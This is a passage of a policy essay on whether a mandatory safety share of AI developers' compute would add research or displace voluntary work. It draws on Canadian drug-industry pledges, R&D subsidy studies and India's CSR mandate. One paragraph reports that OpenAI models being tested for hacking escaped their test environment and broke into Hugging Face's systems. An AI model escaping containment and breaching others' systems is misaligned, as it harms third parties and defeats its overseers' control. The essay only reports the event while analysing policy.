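After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model. According to Kahn, they wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. This is a change of direction, and outsiders cannot tell whether total spending on safety rose or fell with it.

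*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even a confirmed closure would be weak evidence about the safety share, because a company can close a team and give its work and chips to other teams. It can also keep a team but give it too few resources, as Superalignment's members say happened to them.

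In the same month, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then took several expensive steps. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of whatever it covers, and OpenAI says it will not pass this on to customers.

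This 20 percent has little to do with the one from 2023. It is added on top of some of the company's work, and it goes to monitoring models, not to research into making them safe. Lawmakers setting a floor could easily confuse the two. Suppose a developer with 100 units runs 50 units of risky work and spends another 10 on monitoring it. If the law counts monitoring as safety research, the developer has met a floor of 8 units without doing any research. If the law does not count monitoring, the developer has a reason to skimp on it, because only research earns credit.

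### Counting publications and grading companies

Outsiders mostly have to estimate a developer's share from what it publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index as safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a trend for each company. The safety share of published output was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, contrary to what Anthropic's reputation would suggest.

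If Anthropic's falling share of safety posts tracked compute, its baseline would already be falling without any law. But there are more ordinary explanations. Anthropic's product and capability teams may have started posting more, a possibility noted in the count. Anthropic also publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment site, which the count seems to have missed. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so one extra safety post moves a typical year's share by roughly 17 percentage points before any smoothing.

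A deeper objection is that frontier developers publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable, but share safety findings much more freely. Suppose a developer has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects. If it publishes 8 of each, safety makes up half of its publications but a tenth of its research. If it then publishes 8 more capability projects, the published share drops to a third, even though its research hasn't changed. Google DeepMind has the reverse problem, because it also publishes a lot of science unrelated to frontier models, which makes its safety share look small.

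A count of safety publications cannot show how much companies spend on safety research without a mandate. It might show whether that spending is rising or falling if each company's publication habits stayed fixed, but those habits change when a research company starts selling products. They would change again under a rule that credits only published safety work.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the judgement of seven experts, who graded nine companies on 37 indicators using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the domain that includes technical safety research, the top grade was a D+.

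None of the index's 37 indicators measures the share of compute or budget that goes to safety. The index grades companies on areas including their safety framework, testing and whistleblower protection, most of which require very little compute. A developer could therefore halve its safety compute and keep its grade for some time. It could also get a poor grade after doubling that compute, because its board has no power to stop a release.

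The index is more useful for the bottom of the range, where the Future of Life Institute reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If xAI has no such team, at least one real developer resembles Low, with a baseline near zero, and almost any genuine safety research it did under a floor would be additional. At the top of the range, the index finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Those promises did not concern budgets, but four companies retreating from the same kind of commitment makes it harder to assume that a voluntary 12 percent would stay at 12.

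### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 puts audited-looking precision on the denominator, if not on the share. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, and that it was the largest operating expense. Future commitments came to between $542 and $567 billion. (The SpaceX deals and data-centre leases that Forlini describes separately bring this close to Mowshowitz's $800 billion.)

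These sums cover all purposes and don't separate out safety research. Gan's figure for Anthropic, from a single week of 2026, puts safety research at roughly 4 percent of all compute. If that week was typical, Anthropic was spending around $220 million a quarter on safety compute. That week may well not have been typical, because researchers run large experiments in bursts, and a week with one big safety run could look very different from the next.

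If the 4 percent figure is accurate, though, it weakens the worry about ceiling effects. The developer with the strongest reputation for safety would be below even the 5 percent opening minimum that the AI Futures Project suggests, and far below 12 percent. A mandated minimum would then have little voluntary excess to displace, and relabelling would matter more.

The filing describes one source of pressure on the share. According to Forlini, Anthropic tells investors that it wants to keep improving its revenue per dollar of compute, which stood at about 2.07. Safety research lowers that ratio because it uses compute and brings in little revenue directly. At 4 percent the effect is small, since the ratio would be about 2.16 without any safety compute, but at 25 percent investors would notice it.

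ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that new pressure for profits will test the company's founding commitment. However, ordinary stockholders will not be able to vote down the safety budget because, according to the filing's cover, a trust without a financial stake can elect most of the board, and a company run by the co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters. Still, the duty to weigh profit against the company's public purpose does not require any particular amount of research, so those in control could satisfy it whether they spent 12 percent or 2 percent on it.

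### Safety work that companies would do anyway

There is a general argument that a floor adds less than it seems to, even if every developer is honest. An AI model that leaks data or breaks into other people's computers drives away its developer's customers and brings lawsuits and political trouble. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to pay for safety work until more of it would cost more than the trouble it prevents. If a law or a charity pays for the same kind of work, the developer needs to do less itself, and total effort ends up close to what it would have been anyway.

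Incidents raise the amount of safety work that makes commercial sense. OpenAI added costly monitoring after the Hugging Face breach without a law requiring it, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) announces further steps on security, monitoring and alignment. Other developers could see what had happened and presumably drew their own conclusions. As models become more capable, failures will probably cost companies more, so the commercially sensible amount of safety work should keep rising.

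Suppose an incident leads Low to raise its spending from 2 units to 4 and Middle from 5 to 8, while High stays at 12. The baseline rises from 19 units to 24. A floor of 8 would then add only 4 units, all from Low, instead of the 9 it would have added before the incident. If High cuts back to 8, the floor adds nothing to the total. An evaluator still using the old baseline of 19 would credit the law with 5 units that developers had spent out of fear of another breach.

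Visible failures frighten companies and governments into spending more on safety, and safety work makes those failures rarer. A required share that prevented a string of small incidents could therefore weaken the motive for voluntary work. This would be crowding out, even though the required research had worked as intended. The strength of this effect depends on whether the research prevents disasters or only the embarrassing events that would have warned of them.

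ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* takes nearly the opposite view of commercial pressure, arguing that competition leads companies to put rapid development ahead of safety research. Its first example is the end of Superalignment. It proposes a 25 percent tax credit that would cover only increases in spending over the previous year. Many kinds of research would qualify, including work on data privacy, bias and the way people work with AI, all of which a developer might fund to please its customers.

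The two views can both be right, because they concern different work. Monitoring protects a developer against a breach that could happen next month, and OpenAI paid for it within weeks of having a breach. Superalignment was for a kind of system that did not exist and so could not be sold, and it reportedly lost out on chips quarter after quarter. Companies also have no commercial reason to guard against the harm a disaster would do to everybody else, which in the worst cases is nearly all of the harm.

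How much research a floor adds therefore depends on which research it counts. Developers already do a lot of testing for whether a model gives away passwords, so a mandate for it would mostly pay for existing work. They do little research on controlling much more capable systems, so more of the research mandated there would be extra. But the first kind is also easier to define, audit and relabel, so developers under a general floor will use it first to meet the requirement. A narrower definition would help, but it would also cause more arguments about what belongs in it.

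### The Canadian drug makers' 10 percent

OpenAI's pledge lasted less than a year in practice, which is too short to show how firms behave once they have reached a voluntary target. Drug companies in Canada have a much longer record. From 1969, Canadian law let generic manufacturers copy patented drugs under compulsory licences, usually for a royalty of 4 percent. In 1987, Parliament gave brand-name companies seven to ten years of protection from such licences. In return, their trade association promised that its members would raise their research spending in Canada to 8 percent of sales by 1991 and 10 percent by 1996.

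No company had a quota of its own, and missing the target carried no penalty. But the same law set up the Patented Medicine Prices Review Board, a federal agency that restrains the prices of patented drugs and reports every year on what their makers spend on research. OpenAI's researchers had no comparable agency. The Board's annual reports give the following ratios of research spending to sales, in percent, for all companies selling patented drugs.

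| Period | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1992 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 1993–1997 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| 1998–2002 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 2003–2007 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| 2008–2012 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

The industry's ratio passed 10 percent in 1993, three years early, peaked at 11.7 percent in 1995, and fell below 10 percent in 2001. The ratio for the association's members fell below 10 percent in 2003. By 2016 the ratio for all companies was 4.4 percent, lower than when the Board began to measure it.

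Research spending itself, though, rose from about 166 million Canadian dollars in 1988 to 626 million in 1995 and about 1.3 billion in 2007. The ratio fell between 1995 and 2007 because sales tripled while research spending only doubled. Spending didn't fall until after 2007, and was below a billion by 2011. A critic could say in 2007 that the companies had broken their promise, and the companies could reply that they had never spent more. The same dispute is likely over any AI developer whose compute doubles every year or so.

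If the ratio had stayed at 6.1 percent, the companies would have spent about 325 million dollars in 1995, so the bargain added at most roughly 300 million that year. The companies would probably have spent some of that anyway. Stronger patents alone don't obviously explain the early rise, since a Canadian patent protects sales in Canada equally well if the company developed the drug in New Jersey. The promise is a more likely explanation, because it was specifically about research in Canada. But a multinational could keep it by moving a clinical trial to Canada, which would increase Canadian research without adding to medical research overall.

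The two sides have also disagreed about what counts as research. The Board uses the definition in the tax rules of December 1987, which leaves out market research, sales promotion and routine testing. The industry has long complained that this definition is out of date and misses newer ways of paying for research, such as some grants to outside institutions and investments in young companies, and it has commissioned studies that reach higher figures. Critics have complained that most of the money went to clinical trials and only a small part to basic research. The advantage of a fixed definition is that companies could not improve the ratio by widening it. The long decline might be somewhat exaggerated if research moved into forms the old rules miss, but it would take a lot of uncounted research to raise the ratio from 4.4 percent back to 10.

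The 10 percent target seems to have worked for a while. The ratio rose steadily and reached 10 percent ahead of schedule. The industry as a whole then stayed above 10 percent for eight years, so the target did not act as an upper limit. It was plainly not enforced as a minimum, because nothing happened when the ratio later fell below it.

Individual companies may still have treated the pledge as a ceiling. The industry average would not reveal this, because three firms of equal size average 8 percent whether they all spend 8 percent or spend 4, 8 and 12 percent. Testing for a ceiling effect would require following the companies that were above 10 percent in 1987 to see whether their shares fell while the others' rose. An industry-wide pledge also gives each company a reason to leave the spending to others, which a floor for each developer would not.

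The timing suggests why the promise stopped working. While the ratio was rising, the companies still wanted something from Parliament, which abolished compulsory licences for drugs altogether in 1993 and reviewed that decision in 1997. Trade agreements that took effect in 1994 and 1995 obliged Canada to keep strong patent protection whatever the companies spent. The ratio began to fall soon after the review. Mergers and the closure of research sites in many countries may also have contributed, so the timing is only suggestive. But it is consistent with companies keeping research high for as long as a government could still take back what it had given them. AI developers that fund safety research to avoid a law might cut back in the same way, even if legislators simply dropped the idea.

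## How far public research subsidies displace private spending

The Canadian promise covered a whole industry, so there were no similar companies outside it for comparison. The effect of research subsidies is easier to study because some firms receive them and others in the same industry do not. Economists have compared the two groups to estimate what the recipients would have spent on their own. Their estimates range from full crowding out to several dollars of extra private spending for each dollar of grant.

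Comparing subsidised firms with unsubsidised ones can be misleading because the two groups differ in other ways that affect research spending. *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (Lach, 2000) shows this with data on Israeli manufacturers. In 1995, subsidised firms spent an average of 8.7 million shekels of their own money on research, and unsubsidised firms spent 1.3 million (both in 1990 prices). But the subsidised firms also had twice as many employees, and almost all of them were in electronics or chemicals, where most of the research happens anyway. Among firms that had received no subsidy the year before, the gap disappeared. The newly subsidised firms spent more than the others in two of the five years, less in two and the same in one, and chance could explain all of the differences.

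A grant programme for AI safety would produce the same misleading correlation. Developers with large safety teams would be the most likely to apply and win, so grant recipients would do more safety research than other developers even if the grants had no effect.

### What a grant changes inside a firm

Economists call a project *marginal* if the firm runs it only because of the grant. The firm may also start or drop other projects in response, and Lach works through the combinations. In the table's hypothetical example, the government pays 5 of the 10 units a project costs, and the firm has one other possible project, which costs 8.

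| Without the grant, the funded project | Effect on the other project | Firm's own spending | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not have run | None | +5 | +10 |
| Would not have run | Starts, because it can share the new laboratory | +13 | +18 |
| Would not have run | Closes, because the firm is short of engineers | −3 | +2 |
| Would have run anyway | None | −5 | 0 |
| Would have run anyway | Starts, because the grant frees money | +3 | +8 |

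The firm's own spending can therefore fall even when the grant goes to the right project. In the third row, the project needed the grant, but the firm cut its own spending because it could not staff both projects. Private spending can also rise when the project did not need the grant, as in the last row.

As the table also shows, "no effect" in this literature means that a firm's own spending stays the same, so total research rises by the full amount of the grant. The government spends 5 units of money and gets 5 more units of research, with neither crowding out nor crowding in.

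### Two studies of one American programme

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) began in 1983. It requires federal agencies with large research budgets to set aside a percentage for grants to small firms, first for testing an idea and then for developing it. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, asked whether these grants increased research or went to firms that would have increased it anyway.

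To isolate the effect of grants on firms' own research spending, Wallsten used an *instrumental variable*, something that changes a firm's chance of getting a grant but has no other connection with its research spending. Wallsten explains in *The R&D Boondoggle* that agencies have to spend their whole SBIR budget, so a firm whose work falls under an agency with a large budget will win more awards than an equally inventive firm in another field. If firms in well-funded fields also spend more or less of their own money on research, the grants are a likely cause.

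In a simple comparison of 481 firms, each development award was associated with about 2 percent more employment, a statistically significant difference. After the instrumental-variable correction, the estimate fell to 1 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Wallsten estimated that each development award, worth about $500,000, reduced a company's own research spending by about $530,000. This is the best-known evidence for full crowding out, but the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from about 16 cents to almost 2 dollars of displacement per dollar awarded. Wallsten had only 81 observations of research spending, because only companies listed on the stock market had to disclose it.

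The result has two other weaknesses. First, listed companies can sell shares to pay for research, so they are the small businesses least likely to need a grant. Second, SBIR money is a fixed percentage of an agency's outside research budget, so an agency with a lot of it also has a lot of other research money, which could affect what firms in its field spend. Finnish researchers have used a more credible instrument, based on EU rules that give sparsely populated regions more research money. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro 2026) describes two such studies, both of which found that the grants raised firms' own research spending.

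Wallsten urged agencies to reveal which applicants had narrowly lost, so that evaluators could compare them with the narrow winners. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) makes this comparison for the Department of Energy's part of the same programme. The average competition there has about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. Department officials rank the applicants without knowing how many a separate office will decide to fund, so whether the second-ranked firm wins is largely a matter of luck. Comparing firms just above and just below a funding cutoff is called a *regression discontinuity design*, and it comes close to a randomised experiment.

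An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports that a first-stage grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10 to 19 percent and its chance of having any revenue from 52 to 63 percent. A later evaluation for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), reports that winning a grant raised a firm's employment by about 19 percent and its patents, weighted by later citations, by about 250 percent. The effect on patents shrank by 20 percent with each SBIR award a firm had already won.

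These results don't directly contradict Wallsten's, because Howell did not measure firms' own research spending. The grants attracted more venture capital, but firms could have spent some of it on marketing rather than research. The two studies may also describe different firms. The NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of this research, says that SBIR awards seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. In Wallsten's sample, 61 of the 513 firms had each won more than ten awards in three years.

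Howell also tested why the small grants worked, and concludes that firms used the money to build and test a prototype, which let investors see that the technology worked before they paid for the next stage. Investors had little reason to treat an award itself as a sign of quality, because the officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed. The second-stage grants of up to $1 million had no measurable effect on firms' growth. Nearly 40 percent of first-stage winners never applied for one, and a disproportionate share of those firms had already found venture capital.

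### Israel and France

The Israeli programme that Lach studied usually paid half the cost of a project, and the firm had to pay the other half. The law required officials to fund every eligible proposal, and they approved about 70 percent of applications. Because officials did not rank proposals, Lach compared changes in spending between subsidised and unsubsidised firms, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Between 1990 and 1991, for example, 11 newly subsidised firms cut their own research spending by an average of 27 percent, while 54 firms that remained without a subsidy cut theirs by 18 percent. The estimated effect of the subsidy is therefore a reduction of 9 percentage points, but with a standard error of 27 points, this estimate is far too uncertain to rely on.

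After pooling all the years and allowing for delays, Lach estimated that a subsidy reduced firms' own spending by about 30 percent in its first year but raised it by about 38 percent in the second. Lach suggests that projects start slowly, so firms use the public money first and their own money later. An evaluator who stopped after one year would have mistaken this delay for heavy crowding out. The same could happen with an AI developer that spends its first year under a floor hiring people.

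The published version, *Do R & D subsidies stimulate or displace private R & D?* (2002), found that each shekel of subsidy led small firms to spend 11 more shekels of their own. For large firms, Lach (2002) found a negative but statistically insignificant effect. Because large firms received most of the money, the average effect across all firms was only 0.23 extra shekels per shekel of subsidy, also not significant. The average in the working paper was 0.41.

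The figure of eleven shekels is hard to take literally, since a firm that only paid its half of a new project would add one shekel for each shekel of subsidy. The contrast between small and large firms is more believable. It also mattered for the budget, because in 1995 firms with more than 300 employees received 82 percent of the subsidies, while firms with up to 100 received about 6 percent.

Marino, Lhuillery and colleagues (2016), in *Additionality or crowding-out?*, used much more data, covering French firms from 1993 to 2009. They matched each subsidised firm with unsubsidised firms that were similar in size, industry, exports, ownership, past subsidies and previous research spending. The subsidised firms spent 39 percent more of their own money on research than the firms they were matched with.

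However, matching cannot account for differences that are missing from the data, such as how ambitious a firm's management is. Marino and colleagues therefore also compared how fast spending grew, which removes the effect of any difference between firms that stays constant over time. This reversed the result. In most comparisons, own spending grew 9 to 23 percentage points more slowly at firms with a subsidy, or with a larger one, than at their matches. Among firms that also received research tax credits, the gap was 14 to 26 points.

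The size of the subsidy mattered too. Compared with no subsidy, small subsidies had no significant effect on growth, and medium and large ones reduced it. In a finer comparison among recipients, displacement appeared at subsidies of €20,000 to €55,000 for firms without tax credits and €145,000 to €1.8 million for firms with them. A few companies that received more than €10 million increased their own spending.

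The French estimates are too large for crowding out alone to explain. Recipients of medium subsidies without tax credits got an average of €112,000, and a typical firm among them spent about €2 million of its own on research. Even growth that was 9 points slower would mean roughly €180,000 less private spending, whereas a firm that replaced its own money with the subsidy would have cut €112,000 at most. The rest of the slowdown may have come from firms applying when their research was at a peak, or from a first-year dip like the one Lach found in Israel. The French study is good evidence against trusting the 39 percent, but weaker evidence on how much private spending each euro displaced.

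### What the studies show together

In *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, Dimos and Pugh (2016) combined 52 studies published since 2000 using meta-regression, a statistical analysis in which each observation is an estimate from an earlier study. This let them correct for differences in samples and methods, and for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often. They rejected the hypothesis that subsidies crowd out private research spending, but found no evidence that subsidies substantially increase it. On average, then, a subsidy seems to increase total research spending by about the amount of the subsidy, with little additional private money.

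The estimates vary widely around the average. Ugur and Trushin (2018), in *Asymmetric information and heterogeneous effects of R&D subsidies*, point out that more than 40 percent of the estimates that Dimos and Pugh collected show crowding out or no effect. That figure overstates the problem because it combines two very different outcomes. Where an estimate concerns a firm's own spending, no effect means that the public money added its full value to research. Some of these estimates also come from samples too small to detect an effect, such as Lach's comparison of 11 firms with 54.

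Newer reviews are more favourable to subsidies. In a 2004 survey of 28 studies, summarised by Ugur and Trushin, crowding out was the most common result; 11 studies found it, while 7 found additionality. Fornaro's 2026 review of about 20 years of research concluded that both grants and tax credits generally lead firms to spend more of their own money. *The impact of policy support on firms' innovation outcomes and business performance* (Becker, 2019) reports the same shift and attributes it partly to better methods of dealing with selection.

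Better methods don't always give results more favourable to subsidies, though, as the French reversal shows. Fornaro also relies on published results without correcting for publication bias, while Dimos and Pugh correct for it and find a smaller effect. Their average is probably the better guide for a typical programme.

### Why the results differ

Access to finance explains much of the difference between firms. Small and young firms are more often short of funds, which fits the results from Israel, the US energy programme and Ugur and Trushin's work on Britain. Howell also found larger effects in years when venture capital was scarce, so the shortage of money seems to matter more than firm size itself.

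Two findings don't fit the idea that grants add most to research when firms are short of money. In France, displacement was stronger at firms with fewer than 100 employees, though the data left out manufacturers with fewer than 20, which might have been the ones most in need of money. In Britain, Ugur and Trushin found crowding out after the financial crisis, when loans were hard to get and a grant should have helped most. They suggest that firms expected less profit from research in those years and so did less of it even with public money. For a grant to add to research, a firm must be short of funds and also have a project it still wants to run.

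The amount of support also matters. *When more is not better* (2025) studied Spanish manufacturers from 2008 to 2018 and found that firms' own research spending first rose and then fell as subsidies covered more of their research, except at very large firms. Becker reports the same pattern from earlier work. Suppose a firm spends 10 units on research and would spend 13 if it could afford to. It can use a grant of 3 entirely for new projects. With a grant of 9, it will spend 3 on new projects and use the other 6 to replace its own money.

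Officials can make crowding out more likely by choosing the best proposals. SBIR guidelines told them to look for technical merit and commercial potential, which Wallsten notes are the criteria a private investor would use. Many of the chosen projects then reach the market, which makes the programme look successful. In 1991, a congressman who supported SBIR praised it because about one project in four had produced a new commercial product, a figure that does not show how many of those products would have existed without the grants.

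Asking applicants why they need a subsidy is not enough to prevent displacement. Britain's main funding agency makes firms explain why they need public support and why private finance may not be available, but Ugur and Trushin still found that subsidies displaced private spending at large and old British firms.

In a later version of their study, Ugur and Trushin also found that subsidies were less likely to add to basic research. That is discouraging for work on AI systems that do not exist yet, which is more like basic research than product testing. However, the firms they studied could choose how to respond to a subsidy, while a law could require spending on this kind of work specifically.

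### When the money goes into higher pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, measures how much extra demand increases the price of scarce research inputs, a problem David and colleagues raised. Most research spending is salaries, and training a physicist takes years, so when a government suddenly spends more on physics, the money mostly goes to higher pay for existing physicists.

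Using US survey data on wages, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column about the study, mining and civil engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get the same increase. A general boom in engineers' pay is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

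Goolsbee estimates that the usual figures for the effectiveness of research policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, a policy that appears to add 100 units of research actually adds between 67 and 77. Public funding raises researchers' salaries, and firms that receive none of it must pay the higher salaries too, so they can afford less research. An evaluator might well have used these firms as the unaffected comparison group, even though the policy crowded out some of their research.

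A study of OECD countries cited by Fornaro also suggests that subsidies raise researchers' pay, since they increased research spending much more than research employment. Howell found that wages rose by about 11 percent at firms that won energy grants, but probably for a different reason, because a $150,000 grant is too small to raise market wages for engineers. Howell and J. David Brown think that small firms short of cash had been paying staff less in exchange for higher pay later, and used the grant to make up the difference.

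For AI safety, the effect can be put into numbers with the three developers from the earlier example. If the law requires 8 percent of research budgets and High stays at 12, safety spending rises from 19 units to 28, or by 47 percent. How much research this buys depends on the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage by which the supply of research grows when its price rises by 1 percent. If spending grows by a factor g and the elasticity is ε, the amount of research grows by

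g^(ε/(1 + ε)).

With a supply elasticity of 3, research measured at the old prices rises to 25.4 units, a gain of 6.4 instead of 9. With an elasticity of 1, the gain is 4.1. With an elasticity of zero, the developers pay 47 percent more for the same research. Supply is probably not very elastic in the first year because there are so few experienced safety researchers.

If Low hires a researcher from a university or a nonprofit, its own safety research grows, but the world's grows only to the extent that the researcher gets more done with Low's chips and models. An audit of the three developers would count Low's whole increase as additional.

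A floor measured in compute avoids part of this problem, because Low has to move 6 units of chips to safety research however much researchers are paid. But chips are scarce too. If Low tries to replace the ones it took from customers or training, it will push up rental prices for everybody, including nonprofits that rent chips for safety research. Chips also add little without skilled staff. If Low has the staff to use only 4 units well, it will fill the other 4 with whatever experiments are easiest to run.

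AI systems that do research make the supply of human researchers less of a constraint. For tasks that these systems do well, the supply of research labour is as elastic as the supply of chips, and Goolsbee's effect should largely disappear. The scarce inputs are then chips and the people who choose the questions and check the answers. Suppose one researcher can direct AI systems that use 1 unit of compute. Low then needs eight researchers to meet the floor, up from two, and competition for them may push pay higher than before. If better systems let one researcher direct 4 units, Low can comply with the two it already has.

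### From a grant to a legal minimum

Anyone evaluating a required safety share would have far less data than any of these economists had. Even with 81 observations, Wallsten's estimate ranged from 16 cents to almost 2 dollars. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and nobody could match each one with a similar company that the law doesn't cover. The subsidy studies are therefore more useful for understanding how firms respond than as a model for measuring the law's effect later.

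The idea of the marginal project applies to legal mandates almost exactly as it does to grants. Low and High together would report 20 units of safety research, of which at most 6 would be additional. A regulator who credited the law with all 20 would repeat the congressman's mistake about SBIR.

Firms also adjust their other projects, and a floor gives them more reason to do so than a grant does. In the third row of the table, a firm short of engineers closed one project to staff another. If the law counts only research, Low could similarly move people from monitoring to research. Its reported safety research would rise by 6 units, but its overall safety effort would rise by less. The regulator would notice only if it also looked at the work the law does not count.

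The benefit of easing financing constraints mostly does not apply to Low, which spends little on safety by choice. The required research might slightly resemble the start-ups' prototypes if it proves so useful that Low's managers decide to pay for more. But investors in energy start-ups wanted technology they could sell, and much safety research has no buyer even when it works.

For a developer that is short of money, a floor has the opposite effect from a grant. The developer has to fund the required research itself, and may have to give up other research that would have attracted its next investors. A law could exempt such firms or give them compute for their safety research, but giving them compute would be a subsidy, so the evidence on small grants would apply to it.

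## India's requirement to spend 2 percent of profit on social causes

In April 2014, India began requiring larger companies to spend at least 2 percent of their profit on social causes such as schools, clinics and the environment. The government gave them no money for this, so the law resembles a requirement to spend a set share on AI safety much more closely than a research grant does. Some companies already spent more than 2 percent and many spent less or nothing, so researchers can see what both groups did after the minimum took effect.

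### Section 135 of the Companies Act

Section 135 of the Companies Act 2013 applies to any company operating in India that passes at least one of three thresholds: a net worth of 5 billion rupees, sales of 10 billion, or a net profit of 50 million (about $770,000 at the time). Whether a company is covered usually depends on its profit, because about half of India's listed companies pass that threshold and far fewer pass the other two. A covered company must spend 2 percent of its average pre-tax domestic profit over the previous three years on what the law calls corporate social responsibility (CSR). It must also set up a committee of directors to plan the spending.

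At first, the 2 percent requirement was a "comply-or-explain" rule. A company that spent less stayed within the law if its board published the reasons, and nobody had defined what counted as a good reason. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) checked the first-year reports of 53 of the largest companies. About a third had spent the full 2 percent, and nearly all the rest had explained why they hadn't. Many wrote that the rule was new and that they had not found enough worthy causes in time.

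The government's broad list of acceptable causes includes health, education, the arts and technology incubators at public universities. Companies can't count spending abroad, spending meant to benefit employees or political parties, or anything they would have done in the normal course of business. A drug company therefore can't count its ordinary clinical trials. But a donation does not have to be new. A company that was already giving away 3 percent of its profit complied without changing anything, and could have cut its giving by a third and still complied.

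### What investors thought it would cost

Before 2014, most Indian companies did not have to disclose their social spending, so Dharmapala and Khanna began with share prices. The press first reported the plan, including the 2 percent requirement and all three thresholds, on 6 August 2010. For each company, Dharmapala and Khanna used a year of earlier data to predict how its shares would move with the market, and added up the differences between actual and predicted returns over the seven trading days around the news. They then compared companies just above the 50 million rupee profit threshold with those just below it, much as Howell compared narrow winners and losers of energy grants.

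The companies above the threshold lost 2.6 to 3.3 percent of their value relative to the others, depending on the method. Both estimates are borderline, since a gap that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. There was no such gap at made-up thresholds of 100 and 150 million rupees, which makes the result somewhat more credible. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value*, used a similar method with different dates and found a fall of 4.1 percent.

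If a company gives away 2 percent of its profit every year and gets nothing back, its shares should lose roughly 2 percent of their value. A fall of 3 percent suggests investors expected the company to gain almost nothing and to spend some extra money on committees, reports and managers' time. They also expected a strict mandate at that point, because the comply-or-explain version came later. Most companies near the threshold reported no social spending before the law, so they resemble Low, the developer that spends 2 units on safety because it wants to spend 2. The fall in share prices suggests that such companies had good commercial reasons for spending so little, and that they would look for the cheapest way to comply.

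Investors may also have expected companies that already spent more than 2 percent to treat the requirement as a ceiling and cut back. The estimated effect on those companies was a gain of about 2 percent, which is consistent with this, but there were only 19 of them and the gain was not statistically significant.

### The largest companies before and after

Data are lacking except for the 100 largest listed companies, which India's securities regulator had required to report their social spending since 2012. Dharmapala and Khanna collected these companies' figures by hand for the year before the law took effect and the first year under it. After they dropped companies with missing data or losses, 55 remained.

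| Spending before the law | Companies | Share of profit, 2014 | Share of profit, 2015 | Billion rupees, 2014 | Billion rupees, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 percent | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| 2 percent or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |
| All | 55 | 1.15% | about 1.6% | 30.6 | 35.6 |

The 45 companies below the floor increased their spending by 8.5 billion rupees, and the ten above it cut theirs by 3.4 billion. Crowding out therefore cancelled 40 percent of the gain, but total spending still rose by about a sixth. The cuts were this large because the ten companies had accounted for more than half of all the spending. They gave up about two thirds of their excess over the floor (0.47 of 0.7 percentage points), while the other 45 closed a little over half of their shortfall (0.65 of 1.2 points).

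The obvious objection is mean reversion. Social spending varies from year to year, so a company selected because it spent a lot in 2014 will tend to spend less in 2015, regardless of the law. Dharmapala and Khanna reasoned that mean reversion would move companies towards the old typical level of about 1 percent, not towards 2 percent. Among the 45 companies below the 2 percent floor, those that had spent between 1 and 2 percent increased their spending by 0.4 percentage points on average, when mean reversion alone should have reduced it.

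This test is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out the ten companies whose cuts need explaining. Suppose the law raised every company's spending somewhat while the usual ups and downs continued. Spending would rise a lot at companies below 1 percent, rise less at those between 1 and 2 percent, and perhaps fall at those at the top. Actual spending followed this pattern, and the lowest group's rise of 0.83 percentage points was twice the middle group's. The distribution of companies is better evidence, because random variation would not gather them at the 2 percent required by law. In 2014 the shares of profit they spent were widely spread, but in 2015 a large cluster appeared at 2 percent, with companies moving there from both above and below.

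Still, with only ten companies, one or two large ones could account for much of the 3.4 billion. The law covered all the largest companies, so there was no exempt group to compare them with. Parliament passed the law in August 2013, in the middle of the "before" year, so some companies may have already started to adjust.

### Five years on each side

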